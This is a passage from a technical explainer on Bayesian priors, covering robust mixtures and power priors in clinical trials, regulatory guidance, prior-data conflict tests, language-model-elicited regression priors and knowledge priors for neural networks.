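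The next table compares the safeguards on the original photograph and on a blurred one that fits all three toads equally well. If the map is right, the first row is the correct answer, and any difference from it is error the safeguard introduces.

| Treatment of the map | Clear photograph, European | Clear photograph, spiny | Blurred photograph, European |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used unchanged | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.001 |
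| Power of 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.022 |
| Floor of 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.010 |
| Mixed with 10% uniform | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.034 |
| Ignored | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.333 |

These results depend on the settings, so they can't be used to rank the methods. A mixture with 3% uniform would give every species a probability of at least 0.01 and behave almost exactly like the floor. A uniform part also protects less as the list grows, since 10% spread over 8,142 species is only 0.000012 each. A vague part limited to species found in the wider region would protect better.

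If a map is either right or useless for the whole region, we can test it using several photographs together. The weight on knowledge is 58% after one toad with this degree of conflict, 17% after a second, and 3% after a third.

### Borrowing from earlier clinical trials

Clinical trials offer the same opportunity, because every patient in a group provides evidence about one number, such as the share who improve. Trial statisticians have the most practice in borrowing outside information, mainly because patients can be scarce. A trial for a rare disease may struggle to find enough patients for its control group, which receives a placebo or the usual treatment. Statisticians could add control patients from earlier trials, but those patients may have been less ill or received different care.

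A power prior counts each earlier patient as a fixed fraction of a new one by raising the likelihood of the earlier data to a power between 0 and 1. *A decision-theoretic approach to Bayesian clinical trial design and evaluation of robustness* describes a version that picks the power that makes the new results most probable, so the earlier data count for less when they conflict with the new results.

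Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors in Clinical Trials with Historical Control Information*, proposed what has become a standard mixture. It has three steps:

1. Combine the earlier control groups in a meta-analysis, which estimates both the average result and how much it varies between trials.
2. Use this to predict the result in a new control group. The more the earlier trials disagree, the wider the prediction.
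3. Mix the prediction with a vague prior, whose weight is the probability that the new trial differs from the old ones.

*Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* explains that a weight of 1 on the vague part amounts to analysing the new trial separately, and a weight of 0 keeps the full historical prior.

For an illustration with a single earlier trial, suppose 20 of its 100 control patients improved, and the new trial has 20 control patients. The power prior counts each old patient as a fifth of a new one, and the mixture starts with half its weight on the old data. The table gives the estimated share of control patients who improve:

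| New patients who improved | New patients only | Old patients in full | Power of 0.2 | Robust mixture | Mixture's final weight on old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | 23% | 20% | 20% | 21% | 81% |
| 8 of 20 | 41% | 23% | 30% | 34% | 37% |
| 12 of 20 | 59% | 27% | 40% | 59% | 1% |

Counting the old patients in full keeps the estimate below 30% even when 12 of the 20 new patients improve. The power prior only partly discounts the old data, while the mixture gives it almost no weight. In the middle row, the difference could still be due to chance, and the mixture's estimate falls between the other two.

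The first row shows the results when the old data were right. Counting the old patients in full gives a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points. The mixture gives 5.2, the power prior 6.2 and the new patients alone 8.7. So the mixture loses some precision, but less than the power prior does in this example.

The starting weight is hard to justify. According to *Multivariate Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing for Repeated Measures Data*, it should in principle express a belief about which part of the mixture is right, but statisticians often choose it to keep error rates acceptable. They worry most about type I errors, in which an ineffective drug is declared effective. If 40% of control patients would improve but the old data pull the estimate down to 23%, a useless drug with a 40% improvement rate looks effective. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control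 data* notes that designers can choose the weight to cap this risk across all possible control rates.

*Application of Bayesian methods to accelerate rare disease drug development* gives half the weight to a vague prior for the placebo group in its example, a trial in the brain disease progressive supranuclear palsy. It does this because the Phase II and Phase III patients differ considerably, and to limit false positives.

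*Incorporating individual historical controls and aggregate treatment effect estimates* cites a warning from the statistician Cuffe that borrowing historical data may not increase a trial's power, and may even reduce it, if the trial must control type I error under every possible conflict between those data and its own. Power is the chance of detecting a drug that works.

### Estimating the prior's width from the data

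When a prior covers several numbers at once, the data can also show how accurate its guesses are as a group. Empirical Bayes uses this to set the prior's width. In the simplest case, with uncorrelated features, Zou and Liu's formula amounts to three steps:

1. For each number, square the gap between the guess and the estimate from the data, then average the squares.
2. Subtract σ²/n, the average squared gap that noise alone would produce if every guess were perfect.
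3. Use the remainder as τ², or zero if it is negative.

Suppose there are eight numbers, with σ² = 1 and 20 observations, so noise accounts for 0.05 of the average squared gap. If the average squared gap is 0.06, τ² is 0.01 and the data get 17% of the weight. If it is 0.30, τ² is 0.25 and the data get 83%.

When five or more numbers are being estimated, this method has a lower expected total squared error than using no prior, whatever the true values are. It is a version of the James–Stein estimator from 1961. Zou and Liu point out that the method isn't guaranteed to do better than other priors, such as a moderately wide one centred on zero.

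If all eight guesses were exactly right, chance would still make the remainder positive in about 43% of samples, and the estimates would then move away from the correct values. A single width also gives good and bad guesses the same weight. If seven guesses are perfect and one is wrong by 1, τ² is about 0.125 and the data get 71% of the weight for all eight numbers. The seven good guesses then lose most of their influence, and the bad one still shifts its estimate by 0.29.

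### Testing the prior for conflict

Another option is to test the prior and drop it if it fails. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, define such a conflict as a prior that puts most of its probability on values that would make the observed data surprising. Their test first works out which results the prior predicts, allowing for sampling noise. It then calculates the probability of a result no more likely than the one observed. For a normal prior and a measured average, this P-value is

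P = 2 × (1 − Φ(|measured average − guess| / √(τ² + σ²/n)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

In one of their examples, the prior puts most of its probability on success rates below one half. Nine successes in ten attempts give a P-value of 0.0001, which is clear evidence that the data conflict with the prior. One success in ten gives a P-value of 0.74.

The test can miss priors that do harm. The guess that was wrong by 1 does more harm than good from the second observation on, but if the measured average equals the true value, P doesn't fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 until the seventh. P is 0.34 with one observation, 0.07 with five and 0.01 with twenty. For the guess that was wrong by 0.5, P stays above 0.11 however large the sample is, though that guess does little harm.

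A threshold of 0.05 also rejects a correct prior in one sample out of twenty, and the prior's whole benefit is then lost. The prior keeps its full strength at a P-value of 0.051 but is removed at 0.049. A mixture shifts its weight gradually, and Zou and Liu found it safer than an accept-or-reject rule for priors written by language models.

Evans and Moshonov would sometimes keep a prior that conflicts with the data. With enough data, the prior may have too little influence for the conflict to matter, so they also check how much the prior affects the conclusions. Some statisticians object that a prior expressing a person's honest beliefs doesn't need to be tested for conflict. Evans and Moshonov reply that other people who rely on the analysis should still know about the conflict. *Using Prior Expansions for Prior-Data Conflict Checking* (Nott, Seah and colleagues, 2021) places the prior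 within a larger family of priors and tests whether the data favour moving away from the original. Different families can reveal different kinds of conflict.

### What drug regulators ask for

The US FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) distinguishes static discounting, such as a fixed power, from dynamic discounting, such as a mixture. Dynamic methods protect better against conflict between the prior and the data, but companies have to choose and defend more settings.

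Companies often test a drug in children after it has worked in adults. The FDA gives this as an example of when to discount earlier results. If the adult results were used in the prior at full strength, they would often meet the usual criteria for success on their own, and could outweigh the children's results, whatever they were. The FDA therefore suggests a prior centred on a benefit similar to that in adults, but with more uncertainty. Borrowed data supported the FDA's 2022 approval of Rebyota, which prevents repeated *C. difficile* gut infections. The main analysis of its Phase III trial formally included data from a Phase II trial.

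Before the trial starts, the FDA wants companies to do the following:

- fix the prior and the method of discounting, and justify both
- review all relevant evidence, including evidence against the drug, and explain why they excluded any source
- simulate different degrees of conflict, including the case where the drug has no effect
- report the prior's effective sample size, which is the number of patients its information is worth

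Afterwards, companies should assess how much the prior and the data actually conflicted, and repeat the analysis with other priors that borrow more or less. Most of this advice would also suit late fusion. For a range map, the equivalent of effective sample size is the network output needed to cancel the map's effect, which was 0.9 at the first pond.

The FDA advises against judging a prior's influence by how much it raises the type I error rate, which trials usually hold at 2.5%. That calculation assumes the drug has no effect, which contradicts a prior based on evidence that it works. It also doesn't account for dynamic methods borrowing less when the new data conflict with the prior. If the FDA agrees, a trial can instead succeed by reaching a chosen posterior probability that the drug works. The conclusion then depends heavily on the prior being accurate.

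The trade group BIO worries that parts of the draft, including those on priors and sensitivity analyses, could be too burdensome, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists.

European policy is less settled. The European Medicines Agency's *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) lists robust priors and prior-data conflict among the topics to cover. It leaves open how much weight a prior may carry and what to do when borrowing removes control of type I error. The agency plans to publish a draft of the reflection paper in September 2027 and the final version in June 2028.

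## Putting the prior on a model's parameters

The prior in a clinical trial often describes a single number, such as the share of patients who improve on a placebo. A predictive model has many parameters, which are the numbers that training has to find, and each can have a prior. For example, before seeing any sales, someone modeling house prices might believe that floor area raises the price by a certain amount. Sales data then update that belief, and the updated model makes its predictions without using the prior again.

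A prior on a parameter describes how the inputs relate to the answer, whereas a range map gives a probability to each answer. Every training case is evidence about the same parameters, so enough data will usually correct a wrong prior. This prior belongs to the training level of Cui and colleagues' four levels, because it works like a penalty on parameters that differ from their expected values.

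### Updating the coefficients of a regression

Linear regression multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. Researchers often standardize the features and the outcome first, so that a coefficient of 0.5 for floor area means one extra standard deviation of floor area raises the predicted price by half a standard deviation, with the other features held fixed.

Write β for the list of coefficients, X for the table of features with one row per observation, y for the outcomes and σ² for the variance of the noise. If the prior on β is normal with mean m₀ and covariance S₀, the posterior is also normal, with covariance S_n and mean m_n:

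S_n = (S₀⁻¹ + XᵀX / σ²)⁻¹

m_n = S_n × (S₀⁻¹m₀ + Xᵀy / σ²)

Precision is the inverse of variance. The first line adds the precision of the prior to the precision of the data. The second line averages the estimates from the prior and the data, weighting each by its precision.

Suppose floor area is the only feature, and its coefficient has a prior mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, which is a precision of 25. With a noise variance of 0.55, twenty sales have a precision of 20 / 0.55 = 36.4. If the sales alone suggest a coefficient of 0.2, the posterior mean is

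(25 × 0.5 + 36.4 × 0.2) / 61.4 = 0.32

With 200 sales, it would be 0.22.

With several features, XᵀX also contains information about how they vary together. Evidence about one coefficient, or an error in its prior, then shifts the estimates of the others.

### Asking a language model for the prior

Statisticians have long obtained priors by interviewing experts, a process called elicitation. It is slow, and experts need training before they can express what they know as probability distributions. *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2024) uses a language model instead. The prompt describes the prediction task and its features, and the model returns a mean and a standard deviation for each coefficient, without needing any of the data.

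AutoElicit prompts a language model with 100 versions of the question, made by combining ten rewordings of the general instructions with ten rewordings of the task. Each answer gives a normal distribution for every coefficient, and a mixture of all 100 answers, with random weights, becomes the prior. A linear model with this prior is then fitted to the real data by ordinary Bayesian inference. The language model isn't used for prediction, so the final model takes little compute to run and is easy to inspect.

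Capstick and colleagues tested priors from GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and a compressed version of DeepSeek-R1 on one artificial task and five medical ones. They compared these with a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. In the artificial task, the prompt contained the formula that generated the data. With five examples, predictions made with the elicited priors had about a tenth of the squared error of those made with the comparison prior, and by twenty examples the errors were equal. On a heart disease data set, GPT-3.5-turbo mostly returned the comparison prior, so it gave no improvement, but priors from the other two models improved accuracy considerably.

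The most convincing test used private records, which the language models can't have memorized. Sensors recorded the daily activity and physiology of people with dementia at home, and the task was to detect urinary tract infections. Each label required a urine sample, and the data set had only 371 labelled days from 78 people. The model reached the same peak accuracy with the elicited prior as with the comparison prior, but it did so after about 15 labels, 220 days earlier in the study.

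Experts can also add what they know in plain language. Capstick and colleagues told the models that people with an infection wake more at night, use the bathroom more and are more likely to have had infections before. The priors for those three features moved upwards, but accuracy improved only a little because GPT-3.5-turbo's priors already mostly reflected the same assumptions.

An alternative is in-context learning, where the language model sees the labelled examples and predicts outcomes directly. To see what prior GPT-3.5-turbo used in that setting, Capstick and colleagues asked it to predict outcomes for random inputs and fitted a line to the answers. The resulting coefficients were often close to zero and differed from those the model gave when asked for them directly. After the model had seen examples, its answers followed a straight line reliably on only two of five data sets, and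 it updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires on only one of those two. Updating the prior explicitly with Bayes' rule is therefore safer, at least with a model of that generation.

#### A cancer study where the prior seems to have had no effect

*Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses* (Evans, Felland and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. The study had data on only 28 patients, of whom 8 received conventional radiotherapy and 20 received fewer, larger doses. It estimated the hazard ratio, the death rate in the second group divided by the death rate in the first. Three chatbots reviewed the published trials and proposed priors, which a radiation oncologist judged sensible.

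With an almost flat prior, the estimated hazard ratio was 2.76, with a 95% interval from 0.99 to 10.4. The last column of the table applies the Gaussian update to the logarithm of the hazard ratio, using that result as the evidence from the data:

| Chatbot | Prior estimate (95% range) | Reported result | Expected from the Gaussian update |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.54 (0.85–2.77) | 2.74 | about 1.7 |
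| Gemini | 1.10 (0.77–1.57) | 2.68 | about 1.2 |
| Grok | 1.07 (0.89–1.28) | 2.71 | about 1.1 |

The software probably didn't apply the chatbots' priors as intended. Grok's prior was so narrow that the reported result lies ten standard deviations from its centre, and data from 28 patients can't outweigh such a prior. If the software had applied the priors as intended, the probability that the larger doses are worse would have been about 84% with Gemini's or Grok's prior, instead of the reported 97.5%. Evans and colleagues instead interpret the similar results as a sign that the priors were conservative. The study shows that chatbots can produce plausible priors within minutes, but it is not evidence that those priors improve the analysis. The infection study is better evidence for that.

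### An audit with stronger competitors

AutoElicit's comparison prior was easy to beat because its standard deviation of 1 allows every coefficient to be large, whereas most real coefficients of standardized features are small. Other priors centred on zero do better by estimating a suitable width from the data. In November 2026, Zou and Liu published an audit that compares elicited priors with several of these. For each data set, they measure the gain over whichever classical prior did best. This is a demanding standard, since nobody would know in advance which prior to choose.

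They asked two language models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and the much smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from Google. Both received a fixed prompt, usually three times per data set. The audit then trained regressions on 100 random samples from each main data set and measured the error on the remaining rows. The table gives root mean squared error with 20 training observations. The prior for New York comes from Gemini, and the others come from Claude:

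| Data set | Prior centred on zero, standard deviation 1 | Best classical prior | Language model's prior | Change from best classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York house sales, 2026 | 1.125 | 1.074 | 1.011 | −5.8% |
| California housing, partly simulated | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.691 | −3.2% |
| Diabetes progression | 0.972 | 0.852 | 0.846 | −0.8% |
| California housing, real | 2.193 | 1.726 | 2.160 | +25.1% |

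In the diabetes row, the gain from the language model's prior depends heavily on which prior it is compared with. It lowers error by 13% compared with AutoElicit's comparison prior, but by only 0.8% compared with a zero-centred prior with a better width, and that smaller gain could be chance.

The large loss on the real California data comes from a few extreme test houses. Without test points far outside the range of the training data, Claude's prior instead has the lowest error, at 0.686 compared with 0.705 for the best classical prior. Claude's prior is therefore the better choice for someone who cares mostly about typical houses, but not for someone who has to avoid a few very large errors.

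New York gave the clearest gain. Zou and Liu collected 1,434 sales of small houses there, recorded between 20 May and 30 June 2026, after the models' training had ended, so neither model could have memorized them. The advantage in prediction fell to 3.4% with 35 observations and 2.2% with 50, and it was gone by 100. Even with 20 observations, it came mostly from unusual houses. Without them, the two errors were 0.954 and 0.956, and because prices were standardized, guessing the average price every time would also give an error of about 1. The benefit was clearer in the coefficients, whose total error was 25% lower than with the best classical prior on predictions.

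#### Hiding the names and shuffling the descriptions

A model can't have memorized the rows for new sales, but it may still have learned from older data that large houses cost more. Zou and Liu changed the information they gave the models to find out what the priors depend on.

Zou and Liu first replaced every feature name with a label such as "feature_1" and removed the descriptions. Claude then returned a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every coefficient, and Gemini returned means at or near zero. When they forbade this default, Gemini produced much the same pattern whatever the data: positive for the first feature, negative for the second, positive for the third. Its signs were right 52% of the time, no better than chance. So the information in these priors comes from the meaning of the features.

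In a second test, the New York columns had neutral names, and the true descriptions were attached to the wrong columns. The prior followed the descriptions in all 20 rearrangements. As a result, its error was 10% higher than that of the prior with standard deviation 1.

Shuffling the descriptions had much less effect when the real column names were kept. On 17 of 28 problems, the prior hardly changed. The exceptions included a data set on the energy efficiency of buildings, where the columns are called X1 to X8, so the model had only the wrong descriptions to rely on. The error there rose by up to 53%. Users of this method should check the column names and documentation as carefully as the data.

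Zou and Liu also tried three problems whose exact coefficients aren't published anywhere: the pressure drop in a pipe, the speed of a sinking particle and the cost of production. The prompt described each setting but left out the formula. Gemini gave the right sign to every relevant feature and exactly zero to every irrelevant one, but the sizes were inaccurate. With 20 observations, its priors outperformed a strong classical prior by 5.4% and 7.2% on two problems and matched it on the third. This suggests that the model can infer the direction of an effect without having memorized it.

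#### Why repeating the question doesn't help

AutoElicit asks its question 100 times to try to capture everything the language model knows. Averaging the answers would also bring the result closer to the truth if their errors were independent, but Zou and Liu found that the errors were nearly identical, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.99 across repeated answers, rewordings and the two companies' models. On the partly simulated California data, the average of 20 answers was as far from the true coefficients as a single answer. Averaging 60 answers to 20 rewordings, as AutoElicit would, didn't help either.

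Averaging the answers at least does no harm, but multiplying them together as if they came from independent experts makes the prior far too narrow. Suppose every answer has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the same error of 0.2. One answer gives a 95% interval of about ±0.59, which contains the truth. Multiplying 20 of them shrinks the interval to ±0.13 around the same wrong value, so it misses the truth. In Zou and Liu's test with Gemini, 90% intervals built this way covered 76% of the diabetes coefficients with one answer and 10% with twenty. On California, coverage fell from 42% to zero. AutoElicit's mixture avoids this problem because it keeps the full spread of the answers.

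Much of the shared error has a simple source. Language models tend to report how a feature relates to the outcome on its own, but a regression coefficient holds the other features fixed. Suppose floor area and number of bedrooms have a correlation of 0.8, and their true coefficients are 0.6 and −0.1. Bedrooms slightly lower the price of a house of a given size, because the rooms are smaller. Taken alone, however, each feature goes with higher prices:

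- floor area: 0.6 + 0.8 × (−0.1) = 0.52
- bedrooms: −0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.38

A house one standard deviation above average on both features should sell for 0.5 above average. A prior with means of 0.52 and 0.38 predicts 0.90 because it again double counts, this time by including the benefit of size in the means for both features.

On the California data, this confusion accounts for 97% of the squared error in Gemini's prior. Zou and Liu tried to correct it by giving the model all the correlations and asking for effects with other features held fixed, but the answers barely improved. Converting the answers mathematically made predictions worse. The confusion doesn't fully explain the errors, since in a test with randomly chosen true coefficients, the models still made the same errors after this component was removed.

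#### The stated uncertainty

The smaller a prior's standard deviation, the more data it takes to overrule its mean, so an overconfident language model's errors are harder to correct. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) measured this overconfidence and found that larger models did better, while extra reasoning didn't always help. According to Zou and Liu, 95% intervals from eleven language models contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time.

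Zou and Liu's own figures vary more. Claude's 95% intervals covered all ten coefficients for diabetes but four of ten for breast cancer, and Gemini's covered nine for diabetes and one for breast cancer. A user can't tell from a model's answer whether its intervals cover most of the coefficients or few of them.

One remedy is to keep the language model's means and estimate the widths from the data, as in the empirical Bayes method described earlier. In the test with random coefficients, where the prior was bound to be wrong, this cut the added error from 0.095 to 0.023 on a logarithmic scale. A robust mixture cut it to 0.010. But on the three data sets where the elicited prior did well, the language model's own widths gave errors 0.5% to 2.5% lower than widths estimated from the data.

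#### Eighteen new problems

A researcher who picks the test problems can easily favour a method without meaning to. Zou and Liu therefore wrote down a selection rule before retrieving any further data, then used it to choose 18 more problems from public collections. With 20 observations, Gemini's prior was better than the best classical one on six problems, by 1.7% to 7.4%. On eight, the difference was small, between 1.2% better and 3.7% worse. On the other four, Gemini's prior raised error by 8.8%, 14.1%, 17.5% and 57.4%.

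The losses are larger than the gains, so protecting against them matters more than the count of six gains to four losses suggests. Two of the four harmful cases, including the worst, are artificial data sets whose descriptions don't match how the data were generated. Such mismatches might be rare in real use, but the 17.5% loss was on real air quality measurements.

Zou and Liu compared two safeguards. Their gate accepts the elicited prior if its means are closer to a first estimate from the data than zero is, and otherwise uses the zero-centred prior with standard deviation 1. The other safeguard is a robust mixture of the same two priors. Regret is the percentage by which a policy's error exceeds that of the best policy on the same problem. The table shows the most instructive cases:

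| Problem and number of observations | Elicited prior's error compared with the zero-centred prior | How often the gate accepted it | Gate's regret | Mixture's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throat cancer, computer-generated (20) | 12.6% lower | 2.5% | 13.9% | 7.5% |
| Air quality (20) | 9.0% higher | 100% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| Votes per person (50) | 8.4% higher | 87.5% | 11.2% | 0.0% |
| Energy efficiency (20) | 7.4% lower | 85% | 1.5% | 6.5% |
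| Pollen, simulated (20) | 55.4% higher | 0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The gate's largest regret came from rejecting a good prior, and its next largest from accepting a bad one. The rule is flawed because a prior can be closer to the true coefficients than zero is and still be badly wrong. This can happen on air quality, where two features almost determine the outcome and the true coefficients are therefore large. The mixture's regret never exceeded 7.5%, but it lost most of the benefit on energy efficiency, where the elicited prior should have been trusted fully.

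#### How far the audit reaches

The main limit, as Zou and Liu point out, is that most of the results depend on one small model. Gemini Flash-Lite supplied all the priors for New York, the 18 new problems and nearly all the control tests, while Claude supplied priors for only five data sets. A stronger model could change the number of successes and failures. On breast cancer data, Claude's prior lowered the prediction error from 0.279 to 0.247, while Gemini's raised it to 0.323. A newer Gemini model was also much closer to the true California coefficients, but its errors still had a correlation of 0.96 with those of the other two models. Better models may therefore make smaller errors that are still correlated.

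The tests cover small public tables with four to ten named features and at most 150 training observations. Zou and Liu also warn that neither safeguard detects social bias. If the language model and the data both reflect past discrimination in house prices, for example, the prior will be consistent with the data, so the gate will accept it.

They advise using elicited priors only when someone needs to interpret the coefficients and the prior means are likely to be close to the truth. For prediction alone, a zero-centred prior whose width comes from the data is usually as good. They also tested TabPFN, a network trained to make predictions from small tables. It was 5% to 10% worse than the best prior on three of the four main data sets, but had less than half the error of the best classical prior on the real California data.

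### Priors on the weights of a neural network

This approach depends on coefficients having a meaning. No person or machine can predict what the 4,000th weight of an image network should be. Most Bayesian neural networks therefore give every weight a normal prior centred on zero, which contains no knowledge of the task.

People do know how the whole network should behave. A digit classifier should give the same answer when a digit is slightly rotated, and a model of the hand shouldn't bend a finger backwards. *Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge Priors* (2024) introduces BANANA, a method that turns such rules into a prior on the weights. A loss function measures how badly a network breaks the rule on unlabelled examples. BANANA starts from the usual zero-centred prior and uses Bayes' theorem to shift probability towards weights with a low loss. The resulting posterior becomes the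 prior for the real task.

Ma, Wang and colleagues extend this in *Towards Knowledge-augmented Bayesian Deep Learning For Computer Vision*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026. They argue that a prior alone is too weak. The data's influence grows with the number of training examples while the prior's stays the same, so the network can drift away from the rule. This helped with the toad measurements in the previous section, where more data corrected a wrong guess. But if the data contain a misleading pattern, more data will also outweigh a correct prior. Their method therefore uses the knowledge twice.

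In the first stage, the network trains for three to five passes on unlabelled images, with the rule as its main goal. A network that returned the same answer for every image would obey most rules perfectly, so an extra term keeps the outputs for different images apart. The weights found this way, θ_prior, become the centre of a normal prior:

p(θ | K) ≈ N(θ_prior, H⁻¹)

Here K is the knowledge and H measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from the centre. The prior is narrow in directions where a small change in the weights would break the rule, and wide in the others.

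In the second stage, the network learns from labelled data D, and the posterior has three factors:

p(θ | D, K) ∝ p(D | θ) × p(K | θ, D) × p(θ | K)

The middle factor is the adaptive knowledge likelihood. If φ is the amount by which the network breaks the rule on an image, this factor adds a penalty of

αφ + (β/2)φ²

After each round of training, α rises in proportion to the average squared violation, and β doubles unless that violation has fallen below 70% of its previous value. Training stops when the network satisfies the rule closely enough, usually after about three rounds.

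#### Is this double counting?

Ma and colleagues raise this question and answer that the two stages do different jobs, because the first finds weights that obey the rule and the second keeps the network from drifting away. That is a good reason to expect better training, but it doesn't make the result a correct posterior, because the same knowledge still enters twice. The second time, its strength depends on how much the data conflict with it.

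For a rule without exceptions, this makes little difference. Such a rule gives every set of weights a probability of either zero or a constant, so applying it twice excludes the same weights as applying it once. But most useful rules have exceptions. A digit keeps its meaning after a small rotation, for example, but a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. When the data conflict with the prior knowledge, a robust mixture gives that knowledge less weight, while this method gives it more. The method is suitable for physical limits and other rules that are certain, but risky for rules of thumb.

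#### Results on misleading and unfamiliar images

Decoy-MNIST consists of handwritten digits with misleading patches in the background, and the rule is that background pixels shouldn't affect the answer. The second test uses CIFAR-10, with the rule that removing the colour from a photograph shouldn't change its label. The last column measures how well the network's uncertainty separates CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers, which it hasn't been trained on. It is an AUC, so 50 would be chance. The two lower Decoy-MNIST figures come from PaperNotes, a site that summarizes papers:

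| Method | Decoy-MNIST accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Unfamiliar images, AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-centred normal prior | 80.21 | 92.31 | 86.29 |
| BANANA | 91.32 | 92.88 | 87.16 |
| Adaptive penalty without the learned prior | 98.33 | 92.67 | 83.49 |
| Both stages | 98.37 | 93.13 | 87.34 |

On Decoy-MNIST, nearly all of the improvement came from the adaptive penalty, which kept enforcing the knowledge during training. The learned prior added 0.04 points. A penalty of fixed strength reached only 85.7%, or 86.4% when training started from the learned prior.

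The learned prior matters more in the other two columns. It improves accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about half a point and recognition of unfamiliar images by almost four points, where the penalty alone did worse than an ordinary prior. But the full method leads BANANA by only 0.25 and 0.18 points in these columns, and BANANA's accuracy varied by about 0.27 points.

PaperNotes also reports much larger gains on two tasks. On rotated digits, the score rose from 51.1% with BANANA to 94.7%. In reconstructing hands in 3D from single photographs, the average joint error fell from 19.8 mm to 7.9 mm with joint limits as the rule. On Decoy-MNIST, the lead was largest when the network trained on 1% to 10% of the data. The method takes about twice as long to train as an ordinary group of networks.

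#### What the generalization bound proves

Ma and colleagues also prove that a knowledge prior can give a better guarantee about performance on new data. The proof uses a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits how far the true error can exceed the training error. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

true error ≤ training error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n / δ)) / (2(n − 1))]

P is the prior, Q is the distribution of weights after training, and KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from P. A prior close to where training ends gives a smaller KL and a tighter bound. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, reducing the KL from 200 to 50 lowers the added term from 0.32 to 0.17.

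The theorem states that the bound is tighter with the knowledge prior than with the usual one if Q ends up close enough to the knowledge prior. This is correct but proves less than it may seem to:

- Both bounds apply to the same trained distribution Q, whose true error is the same in either case. The theorem compares two guarantees and doesn't show that knowledge lowers the error.
- Nothing in the proof requires the knowledge to be true. Any prior close to Q would do, including one centred on weights that a lucky guess had produced.
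- Closeness is an assumption. Ma and colleagues expect it to hold with moderate amounts of data and a strong penalty, and to fail when a very large data set outweighs the prior.
- Their main experiments use groups of five separately trained networks. Treated as five exact points, these have an infinite KL from any normal prior, so the bound doesn't cover them directly.

The bound also requires a prior chosen independently of the training data, but the first stage uses images from the task, without their labels. If those are the training images, the proof needs an extra step. The support for the method therefore comes from the experiments, and in the clearest of them the adaptive penalty accounted for most of the improvement.

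## Effects on noisy inputs, noisy labels and biased data

On Decoy-MNIST, the rule about background pixels helped because it came from a source other than the images, which contained misleading patches. A prior estimated from counts in those images would have reflected the patches too. A prior protects only against errors it doesn't share with the network, and most results on noise and bias fit this pattern.

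Four kinds of trouble are easy to mix up. The toads illustrate each:

| Trouble | Example | How a range map could help | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded input | The photograph is blurred | Blur doesn't affect the map | The network stays confident in a wrong answer |
| Wrong training labels | Volunteers called some spiny toads European | The map lowers the wrong name where European toads are rare | The map relies on the same volunteers' names |
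| Training set unlike the place of use | Most training photographs come from one region | The map supplies the local frequencies | Its frequencies come from the same lopsided collection |
| Errors in the knowledge | The map is out of date | It can't, because it causes the error | The photograph is too unclear to overrule it |

Suppose the network and the map each give odds of 9:1 for the European toad, and both learned from volunteers' labels. Multiplying the odds gives 81:1, a probability of 0.988. But if one in five toads that volunteers label European is really a spiny toad, the probability can't be much above 0.8, however high the combined odds are.

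Clustered errors also do more damage than scattered ones. *Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior* (2026) tests a system that infers a person's intention from labels for the actions observed so far. When 20% of those labels were wrong at random, accuracy fell by 4.0 percentage points. When a neural network supplied the labels and got 17.9% of them wrong, accuracy fell by 10.2 points. The network's mistakes clustered around actions that look alike, and several could fall within the same episode, so the remaining labels did less to correct them. Training the system on noisy labels closed most of the gap. Most of the experiments below use random noise, so they probably overstate how well a prior or a second source would protect a system in practice.

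### Blurred photographs and failing sensors

If a photograph is badly blurred, a calibrated network provides almost no evidence, so the combined prediction depends almost entirely on the prior from the map. But because networks tend to stay overconfident on degraded images, several methods estimate how reliable each network prediction is and weight it accordingly.

*Robust Fusion for Bayesian Semantic Mapping* (Morilla-Cabello, Mur-Labadia et al., 2023) combines neural network predictions with a prior for a robot that labels the objects in a room. The robot sees each small block of space in many camera frames. It multiplies its estimate from the earlier frames by the prediction from each new frame, so the earlier estimate serves as the prior. Because the predictions are multiplied, one confident mistake can overturn many correct ones.

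The method has two safeguards. The first mixes every prediction with a uniform distribution. This is the robust mixture from the clinical trials, applied to the evidence instead of the prior. With seven classes and a 10% uniform share, for example, one frame can favour one class over another by at most 64:1. The second runs the network 32 times on each frame, each time with random parts switched off. The method then raises the frame's prediction to a power, which is lower when the runs disagree more. This gives a weighted log pool whose powers change from frame to frame.

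They trained the networks on different image collections from the ones they tested on. The figures measure how well the labelled regions overlap the true ones, in percent:

| Method | Simulated rooms | Real rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the frames | 32.3 | 20.8 |
| Plain product | 36.1 | 25.8 |
| Product with uniform mixing | 39.4 | 25.9 |
| Product weighted by disagreement | 38.8 | 30.1 |
| Both safeguards | 42.0 | 30.0 |

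Unlike in Kittler and colleagues' digit experiment, the plain product beat the average, even though the network was overconfident. Some of the further improvement may come from averaging 32 runs, because the plain product used only one run per frame.

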